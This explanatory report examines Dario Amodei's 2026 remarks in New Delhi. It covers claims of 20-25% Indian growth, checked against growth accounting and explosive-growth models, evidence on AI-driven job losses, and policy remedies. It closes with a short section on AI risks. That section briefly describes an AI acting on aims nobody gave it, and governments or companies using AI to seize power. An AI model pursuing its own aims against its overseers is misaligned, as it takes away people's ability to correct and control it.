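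The three farming projects came before the launch, so they are models for the initiative, not results of it. It is unclear how many pathways the coalition has completed since. It would have to finish about 20 a year to reach 100 by the end of 2030. Nilekani didn't say how many people must use a pathway before it counts, so the coalition could reach its target by writing 100 playbooks, even if few governments follow them.

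## Could AI bring India 20 or 25% growth?

In his conversation with Nandan Nilekani, Amodei wondered whether AI could make India's economy grow by 20 or 25% a year. No large economy has ever grown that fast. India's chances depend on how much of its work AI can do, how much the remaining work slows growth, and whether a poorer country gains more from AI than a rich one.

### What Amodei said

Rahul Matthan asked Amodei what *Machines of Loving Grace* would look like if he rewrote it for India. Amodei began with health, because India has world-class medical research and a very large population to study. He then said he had wondered whether AI could lead to 10% growth rates in the developed world, "which sounds absurd". India has more catching up to do, has strong technical ability and is eager to adopt AI, so he wondered whether it could see "20 or 25 percent growth", according to Digital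 Watch's transcript. He said this also sounded absurd and was "unknown anywhere in the world".

Matthan asked Nilekani what governments should do to achieve the growth "that Dario dreams of". "I don't know about 25 and all that," Nilekani said. "If I get 10, I'll be happy." He recommended more computing power, AI that understands people's own languages and dialects, and agents that hide the complexity from their users.

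Some reports made the remark sound firmer than it was. Business Today (2026) called it a "very ambitious prediction" and described Amodei as talking about "ketchup growth". Voice&Data's *AI Impact Summit Nilekani and Amodei debate AI diffusion in India* (2026) reported it as a suggestion about annual growth, which is closer to what he said. Outlook Business quoted the sentence about India almost in full, but turned his question about the developed world into a statement that AI could bring 10% growth there. Amodei never said "a year", so a reader could take the 25% for a one-off gain. But he was comparing growth rates, and a one-off gain of 25% would equal only about three years of growth at India's present pace.

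The idea goes back to the 2024 essay, where Amodei called 20% annual growth across the developing world a "dream scenario" and "not what happens by default". The 25% he mentioned in New Delhi is five percentage points higher. Half of the 20% would come from better economic decisions, with "AI finance ministers and central bankers" matching or beating the planners behind East Asia's success. The other half would come from the spread of AI-accelerated technology, including medicine. The scenario covers the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so India's growth in 2026 can't confirm or refute it.

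Amodei based the first 10% in this scenario on several East Asian economies that grew by about that much every year in the late twentieth century. But that was their total growth, which already included the gains from technology they adopted from abroad, so adding another 10% for technology counts at least some of the same growth twice.

### How fast 25% is

India is already growing quickly. Its output, adjusted for inflation, rose by 7.9% in July to September 2026 compared with a year earlier, and by 7.8% in the quarter before, according to government figures in Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026). On 4 December the Reserve Bank of India raised its growth forecast for the financial year to 7.5%, according to IANS's *RBI raises GDP growth forecast to 7.5 pc for FY27* (2026). Growth was 7.9% in the first half of the year, so the bank seems to expect about 7.1% in the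 second.

Small differences in growth rates become very large over a decade:

| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 10.2 | 2.0 times |
| 7.9% (India, April to September 2026) | 9.1 | 2.1 times |
| 10% (Nilekani's hope) | 7.3 | 2.6 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times |
| 25% | 3.1 | 9.3 times |

India's output per person is a little under $3,000 at market exchange rates. Ten years of 25% growth would raise it to roughly $25,000, allowing for slow population growth. This is about a third of the $75,000 that Amodei's essay gives for the United States, so India would still have room to catch up at the end of the decade.

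China is the natural comparison because it is the only other country with more than a billion people. Its economy grew by nearly 10% a year on average for three decades after the reforms of 1978, and by about 14 or 15% in its best years since then, such as 1984 and 2007. Amodei's lower figure, 20%, is about twice the rate that the most successful large economy sustained, and well above its growth in those best years.

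Some small countries have grown faster than 25%. Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022, a few years after it began to pump oil from a huge offshore field. Equatorial Guinea's output more than doubled in 1997, also because of oil. The claim that such growth is "unknown anywhere in the world" is therefore true only of large economies. Both countries have fewer than two million people, and one oil field can be worth more than everything else they produce. No single industry in India could outweigh the rest of the economy so quickly.

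### The growth accounting

Economists split an economy's growth into its sources with a formula:

g_Y = g_A + α·g_K + (1 − α)·g_L

Here g_Y is the growth of output, g_K is the growth of capital (machines, buildings and roads), g_L is the growth of labour, and α is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. The remaining term, g_A, is the growth of total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital or labour doesn't explain. Better technology and better management both raise it.

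Suppose α is 0.4, capital grows by 10% a year and labour by 1.5%. Capital then contributes 4 points of growth and labour 0.9. For the economy to grow by 25%, productivity has to grow by 20.1%. (The formula is only approximate at such high rates, but the exact answer is still about 19%.) Under the same assumptions, India's current 7.9% growth requires productivity growth of 3%, Nilekani's 10% requires 5.1% and Amodei's 20% requires 15.1%. To reach 20 or 25%, AI would have to make productivity grow five to seven times as fast as it does now.

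More investment could provide only a small part of the extra growth. India invests about a third of its output. If a country's capital is worth three years of output and 5% of it wears out each year, the country has to invest 45% of its output to make capital grow by 10% a year, and 90% to make it grow by 25%.

### Counting AI as labour

The calculation changes if AI agents count as extra workers. Suppose productivity keeps growing by 3% and capital by 10%. Together they provide 7 percentage points of growth, so reaching 25% requires another 18 from labour. Since labour's share is 0.6, the combined workforce of people and AI has to grow by 30% a year.

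India has roughly 600 million workers, so in the first year it would need AI equivalent to about 170 million more, on top of the growth in its human workforce. If each copy of a model did the work of one average Indian worker, India would need between 10 and 95 gigawatts of computing, based on the earlier estimate of 72,000 to 720,000 copies per 40 megawatts. Amodei told Patel that the whole AI industry was building perhaps 10 to 15 gigawatts in 2026, so even in the best case India would need most of a year's world supply. The following year, it would have to add 30% more labour than it added in the first.

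This makes very fast growth conceivable, because a country can buy computers much faster than it can raise and educate people. One copy might also do more work than one person, since it works day and night. But the formula treats all labour as interchangeable, and more than two-fifths of India's workers are in farming. An AI agent can advise a farmer when to plant, but it can't harvest the crop without a robot.

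An economy nine times the size would also need far more electricity, land and transport, which AI can't supply by thinking. Even if India halved the electricity it uses per unit of output, ten years of 25% growth would require 4.7 times as much electricity as now. Factories need land, and their goods need roads, railways and ports. Someone has to buy the land from its owners, get permission to build and settle any disputes. AI could speed up the design and the paperwork, but how much time that saves would depend on courts and local governments.

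### Models of explosive growth

Some economic models nevertheless produce growth above 25%. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) review the arguments for "explosive" growth, which they define as the world economy growing by more than 30% a year. They think widespread automation followed by such growth is about as likely as not by the end of this century. They warn against putting much confidence in this estimate because it applies economic models to conditions nobody has observed.

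Their argument starts from the fact that investment can create more AI workers but can't quickly create more people. Normally, a country that keeps buying machines gets less and less from each one, because it runs out of workers to use them. If it can also buy the workers, this limit disappears. Output is then:

Y = A·K^β

K now includes machines and AI workers, and A is the level of technology. If β is 1, doubling K doubles output. Part of the output pays for research, which raises A, though new ideas become harder to find as A rises. Let r be the percentage by which technology eventually improves when research spending rises by 1%. Growth keeps accelerating if β + r is greater than 1. One estimate for the United States puts r at 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68, which means that doubling the machines and AI workers only has to raise output by a little more than 60%.

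Erdil and Besiroglu also show that explosive growth is possible without any new technology, if AI workers are cheap enough. In their model, growth passes 30% a year when

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

where s is the share of output that the country invests. They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000. At that price, the country has to invest about 20% of its output, which many countries already do.

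India invests more than that, but the $150,000 comes from American data. Indian workers produce much less with the same effort, partly because of the roads, power supply and institutions around them. If AI workers in India faced the same obstacles, they would also produce less, leaving the country less income to spend on adding more of them. In this model, an economy with a fifth of America's total factor productivity has a cost limit a tenth as high. If AI workers cost $15,000 each, it would have to invest its entire output to reach 30% growth. Cheaper chips, more efficient models or fewer obstacles would reduce the investment needed. Still, in this model AI labour pays for itself fastest where human labour is most expensive, contrary to the usual expectation that poorer countries grow faster as they catch up.

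Regulation is also a bigger obstacle for one country than for the world. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that governments could stop explosive growth only through lasting global coordination, which may be infeasible. That is a good argument about the world economy, since AI could flourish wherever the rules were loosest. But it doesn't apply to a single country like India, which could hold back its own growth without anyone else's agreement.

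Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines more of these mechanisms in one simulation. It links the growth of compute to the share of tasks that AI can do, and that share to investment, innovation and output. Unlike the simple formulas above, it includes adjustment costs, the expense of changing an economy quickly. Users can enter their own assumptions and compare the outcomes, so the model is better for finding which assumptions matter than for predicting the growth rate.

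The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, a reply to Erdil and Besiroglu, calls such work a useful thought experiment with limited methods. It points out that at 30% annual growth the world economy would double every two to three years, which is unprecedented even for developing countries that are catching up fast. No country has ever been able to manufacture workers, which weakens the lack of precedent as evidence against such growth. But the lack of precedent also means that nobody has tested these models at the growth rates they predict.

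### Small estimates and weak links

At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, estimated in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) that AI would raise American productivity by at most 0.66% in total over ten years. He assumed that companies would profitably hand over about 4.6% of tasks to AI and save about a seventh of their cost. Multiplying the two gives 0.66%. The method is reasonable for a technology that makes existing tasks cheaper, but the inputs are based on the AI of a few years ago and don't allow for agents that complete a week's work or for AI that makes discoveries. If AI did half of all tasks and saved half their cost, the same multiplication would give 25%, still spread over a decade.

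Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, takes very capable AI seriously but still expects its effects to be slow. In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, he argues that production is like a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. In the published version, he notes that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. Computers calculate almost instantly, but people still have to decide what to calculate. Jones thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, but only after AI has taken over the vast majority of the weak links.

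Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster coding can speed up AI research, also limits the growth of a whole economy if the tasks AI does and everything else are poor substitutes for each other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5). If AI did unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up 40% of the economy, output would rise by only 67%, or a little over two years of growth at 25%. Ten years of growth at 25% would make the economy 9.3 times as large. To grow that much, AI would have to do unlimited amounts of the tasks that make up 89% of the economy, or 79% if everything else grew at 7% a year in the meantime. AI that works only through a computer couldn't do nearly that much of India's work, so Amodei's figures also require many capable robots. He expects robotics to follow a year or two behind other uses of AI.

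When farming grows slowly, the rest of the economy has to grow faster to make up for it. India's primary sector, which is mostly farming, grew by only 1.2% in July to September, while industry grew by 9.6% and services by 8.8%. If the primary sector is a seventh of the economy and continues at that pace, everything else has to grow by 29% for the total to reach 25%. Low-cost advice for farmers from systems like those Nilekani described could raise the sector's growth, but crops would still take a season to grow.

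Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, test the weak-links idea against American history since the 1950s. They find that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than people's. Automation helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to fast-improving machines. It accounts for about half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a discussion with the two economists. Even so, American growth stayed near 2% throughout, because the tasks people still did held it back.

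The forecasts from this model vary widely. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) cites one result in which output is about 4% higher by 2040 and any growth explosion becomes visible only after 2100. In the fastest scenario, where every machine improves as quickly as computer chips, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026). Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30% by then, because they think automation will happen earlier than Jones is willing to consider.

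Both sides therefore agree that growth would be explosive once AI can do nearly everything. They disagree about how soon that will happen and how much the few tasks AI still can't do would slow growth. The evidence from 2026 partly supports each side. AI has progressed much faster in mathematics and programming than most economists assumed, but the companies that produce far more code with AI have released only slightly more software.

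### Estimates for India and the world

On the day of Amodei's remark, Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund, told the same summit that AI could raise global growth by up to 0.8 percentage points a year, according to the IMF's *A Global Vision for Indian AI* (2026). For India, adding 0.8 points to 7.9% growth would make the economy 2.3 times as large after ten years instead of 2.1 times. Amodei's 25% would require an extra 17 points, about 21 times Georgieva's upper figure.

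Georgieva was describing a different kind of AI. She expected "countless small wins", such as a woman in Nagaland who photographs a tumour with her phone and gets a diagnosis, or a farmer in Kutch who learns which crop to plant. These gains don't require a country of geniuses, so her figure could be right for the AI of the next few years without showing what much stronger AI would do.

RAND, an American research organisation, compared the two kinds by simulating a "Tool World", where AI only assists people, and an "Agent World", where AI works independently and can replace them. Annual growth was 3.8 percentage points higher on average in the Agent World, with a median difference of 2.6. The average is higher because a minority of simulations produced very large gains. RAND describes the results as an upper bound because it assumed that developers can make advanced AI safe and deploy it successfully.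 Adding 3.8 points to India's current rate gives 11.7%. Nilekani would be pleased with that rate, but it is more than eight points below Amodei's lower figure of 20%.

The Indian government's goals are closer to Nilekani's. *AI for Viksit Bharat* (2025), a report from the government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, sets out how AI could help India become a developed country. (Matthan sat on its expert council.) It says India has to grow by 8% a year to do so, has "no option" but to raise productivity significantly, and could use AI as "the decisive lever". India almost reached that rate in the first half of this financial year. On this view, the challenge is to keep growing at 8% for decades as the easy gains run out, and AI could be decisive in that without raising the growth rate.

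### Room to catch up

Amodei's case for India rests on its talent, its eagerness to adopt AI and its room to grow. Room to grow matters most, because a country that starts behind can copy what already works. This explains why India grows about six points faster than the United States. If AI raised growth in rich countries to 10% and India kept its six-point lead, India would grow by 16%. Even if rich countries grew by 13%, as in Jones and Tonetti's fastest scenario, India would reach only 19%. For India to reach 20 or 25% while rich countries grow by 10%, its lead would have to widen to 10 or 15 points.

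AI could widen it by removing things that have slowed copying. A small manufacturer can ask a model for engineering advice that only a large company could once afford, and a nurse can get a specialist's opinion. AI economic advisers would probably help less, because governments have known for decades which policies worked in East Asia. The harder problem is carrying them out against opposition. Amodei wrote that he was less confident about AI's effect on economic growth than about its ability to invent technology, because people constrain an economy in so many ways. He named corruption and weak institutions among the obstacles.

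Patel argued that AI could weaken catch-up growth, which he said happens because poor countries have underused labour that investors can put to work with capital and know-how. If AI makes labour plentiful everywhere, low wages become less of a reason to invest in a country. Amodei replied that growth is stronger when it comes from within a country, and suggested building data centres in Africa and making sure that some AI-driven biotech companies start in the developing world. He said people would still have a role in founding these companies and supervising the AI, at least during the transition.

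India is better placed than most developing countries to follow this advice, since it already has many engineers and a large drug industry. But data centers and biotech companies employ few people, so they can't replace the factory jobs that moved tens of millions of East Asians out of farming. Talent and eagerness are good reasons to expect India to gain more from AI than other countries at its income level, but they don't show that India could double the growth rates of East Asia's best decades.

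The lead could also shrink. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) observes that many developing countries have grown faster than the richest ones for the past 25 years, but predicts that AI will start a new wave of growth in the United States. Amodei similarly told Patel he worried that growth could be 50% in Silicon Valley and places socially connected to it, and not much faster than now elsewhere, which he said would be "a pretty messed up world".

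India could see both outcomes at once, because Bengaluru's technology industry is closely connected to Silicon Valley and most of the country's villages aren't. Suppose a tenth of the economy grew by 50% a year and the rest stayed at 7.9%. National growth would start at 12% and rise as the booming part became a larger share of the economy, passing 25% after six years. India would then have reached Amodei's figure even though nine-tenths of the original economy had grown no faster than it does today. A boom in just a twentieth of the economy would be enough to reach Nilekani's 10%, so his more modest target wouldn't guarantee the inclusion he asked for either.

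## Job losses and economic disruption

Faster growth wouldn't by itself protect the people whose work AI takes over. Amodei ended his keynote by predicting both a bigger "economic pie" and "a time of disruption". Later that morning he told Matthan that his concerns about economic displacement were "of particular relevance to India", according to Digital Watch. He didn't say on either occasion how many jobs might be lost.

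### Half of entry-level office jobs

In an interview with Axios in May 2025, Amodei warned that within one to five years AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20% (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained*). US unemployment was 4.2% in June 2026, so even 10% would mean about ten million more Americans out of work.

Amodei repeated the prediction about entry-level jobs in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He wrote in one passage that AI could "displace" half of these jobs, and in another he described the jobs as "disrupted". Disruption is a much easier prediction to fulfil, because a law firm that has its trainees check an AI's drafts has disrupted their jobs even if it dismisses none of them.

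Counted from May 2025, Amodei's forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. He expects job losses to lag behind the technology because companies adopt it slowly, and he agreed in January that AI was probably not displacing workers yet. Healthy employment figures in 2026 would therefore be inconsistent only with the earliest date in his forecast.

### Why automation usually creates work

The standard reply to such predictions is that automating part of a job makes the rest more valuable. Amodei agrees that this was true in the past and uses farming as an example. Early machines such as better ploughs made farmers more productive and raised their wages. Threshing machines and seed drills then took over whole tasks, but farmers could do more of what remained. If machines do 90% of a job, people can do ten times as much of the other 10%. Farm employment collapsed only when machines did nearly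 everything, and by then people could move to factories and later to offices.

Economists call the middle stage the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who noticed in the 1860s that more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. Whether it saves jobs depends on demand. Suppose machines do a share a of the work at no cost, and the price of the product falls in line with the human labour it still needs. Employment, as a multiple of what it was before, is then:

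jobs = (1 − a)^(1 − ε)

Here ε measures how strongly customers respond to lower prices. If a is 0.9 and ε is 1, customers buy ten times as much and employment stays the same. With the same a, employment more than triples if ε is 1.5 and falls by more than two-thirds if ε is 0.5. If a reaches 1, no jobs are left, however much customers buy.

In May 2026 Amodei used the 90% example, and Lichtenberg describes this as a more moderate position. But the example also appears in the January essay, as a stage before the collapse. In June Amodei again argued that AI may cause lasting job losses, and that this "may be an intrinsic property of the technology", according to Business Today (2026).

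### Why Amodei expects AI to be different

Amodei would bet "pretty strongly" against a repeat of what happened in farming, partly because AI is advancing much faster. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago and only a few per cent do now, a decline of about a third of a percentage point a year. In about two years, AI went from struggling with a single line of code to writing nearly all the code for some engineers. He adds that speed alone would make the transition more painful, but workers could still find new jobs eventually.

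AI's breadth is the more serious problem because it could stop people from switching to other work. Amodei calls AI a "general labor substitute for humans". Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law require similar general abilities, so a graduate shut out of one field could normally try another, but AI is entering all three at once. Unlike a threshing machine, it could also learn whatever new jobs the economy creates.

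He also thinks AI progresses from lower to higher levels of ability within each kind of work. Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong at programming, and he sees the same progression beginning in other office work. Retraining helps people whose skills are out of date, but it helps much less if AI outperforms everyone below a certain level of intellectual ability. Amodei fears that people below that level could become an unemployed or very badly paid "underclass".

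Finally, developers look for the gaps in a model's abilities and train the next model to fill them, which keeps moving a closer to 1 in the formula. Amodei and his critics differ most on this point. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, points out that Claude doesn't handle all the tasks of any occupation in the US government's database. Amodei expects the remaining gaps to close within a few years.

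Some economists reply that, because of comparative advantage, people would keep their jobs even if AI were better at everything. If a model were a thousand times as productive as a person at law but only a hundred times as productive at bookkeeping, it would make sense to use scarce chips for law and leave the bookkeeping to people. Amodei answers that with such large differences, even small costs of dealing with people could outweigh the gain from employing them, and that wages could be very low. If a copy of a model could do a person's whole job for less than $10,000 a year, employers would have little reason to pay the person more than that. The economists' argument is strongest while chips are scarce, because companies would then bid up the price of running a copy.

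### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI is already affecting employment concerns people at the start of their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the American payroll company ADP to follow the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month. They sorted occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could take on.

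Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Their employment in the most exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing them, and the declines occurred mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

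The gap could have other causes. Interest rates rose steeply in 2022, technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, and remote work made some jobs easier to move abroad. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer occupations, and when they allowed for interest rates and remote work. The gap also kept widening long after interest rates peaked.

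Education is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the gap shrinks when Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for it. Part of what looks like an effect of AI could therefore be a weak market for graduates in general. The groups had also begun to diverge in some ways before ChatGPT existed, and the gap is smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. The researchers call their findings descriptive and don't claim that AI caused the gap.

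Even if AI caused all of it, Amodei's prediction would require much faster change. By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. If it keeps widening at that pace, it will be about 36% in May 2030, partly because of growth in the less exposed jobs. The pattern also fits his ladder only loosely. He worries about people with less intellectual ability, whereas young workers lack experience, which they could gain if hired.

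### Little effect on employment as a whole

The same payroll data show no widespread job losses. Employment at the firms grew by about 6% overall between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, from March 2026, Anthropic looked for an effect on unemployment. It measured exposure by what people use Claude for at work, giving full weight to tasks they hand over completely and half weight to those they do with its help. It then used a government household survey to compare the most exposed quarter of workers with the 30% whose jobs had no exposure. The difference between the two groups' unemployment rates had barely changed since ChatGPT's release. The method could detect a rise of about one percentage point, so it would have detected a white-collar version of the 2007–2009 recession, which would double unemployment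 among exposed workers from 3% to 6%.

The study did find that young people were 14% less likely to start a job in an exposed occupation than in 2022, though the result was barely statistically significant. This drop may not raise unemployment among exposed workers, because someone who has never had a job has no previous occupation for the survey to record, and may go back to university instead of looking for work. So although low unemployment is good evidence against mass dismissals, it is only weak evidence against a hiring slump.

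McCrory updated the analysis in July and again found that exposed workers had done no worse than others. He wrote that he didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year. This doesn't necessarily contradict Amodei, his chief executive, because McCrory's forecast ends in July 2027 and Amodei's covers almost three more years.

Employers could also respond by holding down pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a study for the investment firm Apollo, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025. It found no effect on employment but a 6.7% decline in real wage growth in highly exposed occupations after 2023, and a 24.3% decline for service workers. By contrast, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found changes in young people's employment but not in base pay. Low-paid Americans' wages had risen unusually fast after the pandemic, so Edlich and Slok may partly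 have measured the end of that boom.

Anthropic has also published economic scenarios for 2030. A chart in *How AI might reshape the economy* (Brown, 2026) puts the American economy in January 2030 at $33.6 trillion without AI, $34.1 trillion with modest effects, $36.3 trillion with substantial ones and $44.4 trillion with extreme ones. In the worst outcome for workers, one in five white-collar jobs would disappear over four years, according to *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026). That would equal half of entry-level white-collar jobs, the share Amodei predicted, if entry-level jobs are two-fifths of white-collar work and bear all the losses.

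### What Claude's users and Anthropic's staff report

The June 2026 edition of the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, links usage records to a survey of about 9,700 users (Anthropic, 2026). More than a third expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year. 10% thought they were likely to lose their own jobs, slightly below the normal yearly rate of job loss in the United States. But more than a third thought a junior colleague had a more than 60% chance of losing their job.

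These fears have no track record as forecasts, and the respondents aren't typical. About 30% worked in computing or mathematics, compared with 4% of American workers, and only 12% were women. The users who most often handed whole tasks to AI were also the most optimistic about their pay and job security. Their optimism may be justified, or enthusiasts may simply delegate more.

The usage data suggest that AI agents encourage people to delegate work. When users produce a blog post or article with Claude in a chat, they typically go back and forth 13 times, whereas in Claude Code they typically write a single instruction. If more office work moves from chatbots to agents, AI use will more often resemble the kind that Brynjolfsson and colleagues linked to falling employment among young workers.

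Anthropic's workforce is an extreme case. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August AI agents there worked six hours for every hour an employee worked. Output per person rose, and human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. This supports the argument that people will do more of the remaining work, but the company also gave a smaller share of its technical jobs to junior people. Hiring managers increasingly looked for judgement and the ability to work independently, which are hard to demonstrate in a first job.

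### India's IT services industry

India has more at stake in this kind of work than most countries. Its technology industry earns roughly $280 billion a year and employs nearly six million people. Much of its business is maintaining and testing software and running call centres and back offices for foreign companies. Anthropic's March study ranked computer programmers as the most exposed occupation, with Claude already covering 75% of their tasks, followed by customer service representatives. Data entry workers were also near the top, at 67%.

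Indian IT shares fell sharply in early February 2026, about two weeks before the summit, after Anthropic released new tools for office work. The drop reflected shareholders' fears about future profits, which can shrink without job losses. Many Indian IT contracts are billed by the hour, so a company can lose revenue when its engineers work faster, even if it keeps them all.

Hiring was mixed before the tools came out. Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of these companies, announced in July 2025 that it would cut about 12,000 jobs, or 2% of its staff. Its chief executive blamed a skills mismatch, not AI. Infosys planned to recruit about 20,000 graduates that financial year.

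Dismissals are a poor warning sign in this industry because so many people leave by choice. If 15% of a company's staff left every year and it hired nobody, it would shrink by half in a little over four years without dismissing anyone. This would hurt graduates who never got a first job, as in the American payroll data. The industry employs only about 1% of Indian workers, so even a severe hiring slump would hardly change national unemployment. But it would close one of the main routes into the middle class.

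Amodei said in New Delhi that he wanted existing Indian companies, large and small, to keep prospering alongside AI developers. He presented the partnership with Infosys as a way to "jointly win". He said Indian companies know the market and how to serve large businesses, and that Anthropic could add its technology to what they do. The business case is sound, since large firms are slow to adopt AI on their own and Infosys already sells them technical help. In his January essay, though, Amodei expected start-ups to do this connecting work and, if that failed, to displace established companies.

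The partnership could also raise Infosys's profits while the company hires fewer graduates, if installing agents takes fewer and more experienced people than writing code did. The Economic Index gives another reason for concern. Users in poorer countries worried more about losing their jobs than users in rich countries did, and their estimates of the share of their tasks AI could do were about ten percentage points higher.

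### Nilekani's warning

Nilekani, who chairs Infosys, was more worried about the politics. He told the summit that the resentment of blue-collar workers had led to the "train wreck of globalization", and that the resentment of white-collar workers would do the same to AI. He saw a race to the top and a race to the bottom, and said the race to the bottom was moving faster. He said there would be a backlash if people saw AI only creating deepfakes and raising their power bills.

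Amodei's answer was to show "profound, useful cases of AI" quickly. This would help persuade people who see no benefit in the technology, but his own comparison with globalisation suggests that it wouldn't be enough. Globalisation gave hundreds of millions of people cheaper goods, but factory workers who lost their jobs still resented it. Better advice for farmers, though valuable, likewise doesn't compensate an unemployed programmer.

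Amodei wrote in January that a backlash was already brewing, and warned billionaires that if they didn't support a good tax policy, they would get a bad one "designed by a mob".

### Amodei's remedies

Amodei first wants better data on job losses, because governments can't respond to losses they don't see, and he offered to share Anthropic's data with India. He would also encourage companies to do more with the same staff instead of the same with fewer, and to try moving people to new roles before dismissing them. He thinks rich companies might eventually pay employees who no longer produce anything of economic value. He also wants the wealthy to give more away, and says Anthropic's founders have pledged 80% of their wealth. But he considers taxation unavoidable for a problem this large.

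In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) turned these ideas into a policy framework for the United States that proposes stronger measures as unemployment rises from about 5% to 10% and beyond. Anthropic is unusually frank about the evidence for each measure.

| Proposal | How it would work | Evidence and drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| Capital accounts | People own investments, including shares in AI companies | They grow too slowly to help anyone who loses a job soon |
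| Wage insurance | The government tops up the pay of displaced workers who take worse-paid jobs | Promising in the United States, less so in Canada and Germany |
| Retention tax credits | Companies pay less tax if they keep staff and give them new roles | They can preserve jobs but also prop up weak firms and invite fraud |
| Training grants | Courses prepare people for particular employers or sectors | These have raised incomes, while traditional retraining has a mixed record |
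| Longer unemployment benefits | Payments continue automatically when unemployment is high | They did little to discourage job searches in the last two recessions, but many states run them on outdated systems |

If unemployment reached 10%, Anthropic would also support rules that slow job displacement, provided they apply to every company. A firm that slowed down alone would lose its customers to competitors.

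The unemployment rate has a weakness as the main trigger, since a hiring slump among young people may hardly affect it. Anthropic recognises the general problem and wants governments to watch wages and workforce participation too, but it doesn't say what level of either should prompt action.

Help for displaced workers has also failed before. Fortune (2026) reports that Jamie Dimon, the chief executive of JPMorgan Chase, supports such help but admitted that the American programme for workers who lost jobs to the North American Free Trade Agreement "made it too hard to get the benefits". Edwards, an economist, told Platformer that American workers don't deserve to be written off as permanently unable to work. But she wants to overhaul unemployment insurance because the country is badly prepared for mass unemployment from any cause.

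If AI permanently reduces the demand for labour, Amodei would consider a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. He suggested funding it with a tax on "relevant companies" or a higher tax on capital gains, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026). The cost is a serious objection, since paying $1,000 a month to about 270 million American adults would take $3.2 trillion a year, slightly more than the $3 trillion in yearly revenue that Amodei imagines for the whole AI industry, including chipmakers.

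A broader tax could raise enough money only if AI makes the country much richer. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, the economy is $10.9 trillion larger in 2030 than it would be without AI, so the payments would take about 30% of the gain. In the modest scenario, the entire gain would cover only a sixth of the payments.

India would have a harder time raising the money. It could lose export income and the taxes its programmers pay, while most of the profits from the models went to companies in the United States. An American basic income would not help Indian programmers who lost their jobs to those models. Anthropic says its principles apply everywhere but that the right policies depend partly on where companies develop the models. It also notes that only 52% of the world's people have any social protection.

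## Autonomous behaviour and misuse

Amodei's other two risks, autonomous behaviour and misuse, take up half a sentence in Digital Watch's transcript of the keynote. He gives his reasons in *The Adolescence of Technology*, where three of the five main chapters cover these risks.

### Five risks become three

The essay describes five worries that an imaginary national security adviser would have on learning that a country of geniuses had appeared. Amodei named or implied four of them in New Delhi.

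| Risk in the essay | What could go wrong | In the keynote |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | The AI acts on aims that nobody gave it | "Autonomous behavior" |
| Misuse for destruction | A terrorist or a disturbed individual uses AI to kill on a large scale | "Misuse by individuals" |
| Misuse for seizing power | A government or company uses AI to dominate everyone else | Misuse by "governments" |
| Economic disruption | Many people lose their work, and wealth becomes concentrated | "Economic displacement" |
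| Indirect effects | Fast change harms people in unforeseen ways, for example through dependence on AI or a loss of purpose | Not mentioned |

The short version leaves out AI companies. In the essay, Amodei lists them among those who might abuse AI to gain power, since they control large data centers and reach tens or hundreds of millions of people, though he admits that this is "somewhat awkward" for him to say. The short version also doesn't show that he thinks people should probably worry much more about someone seizing power than about lone attackers. In his conversation with Nilekani later that morning, he mentioned authoritarian countries and the control of AI systems but not terrorism.

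### Why training leaves gaps

Developers of a language model choose the text, the tasks and the scoring rule, and training then adjusts billions of parameters until the model scores well. They don't decide what the model will do in each case, as a programmer does with ordinary software. Many different settings of the parameters would score equally well in training but behave differently afterwards. Similarly, the formulas y = x and y = x² give the same answers at 0 and 1 but different answers at 2, so someone who had checked only 0 and 1 couldn't tell which formula they had.

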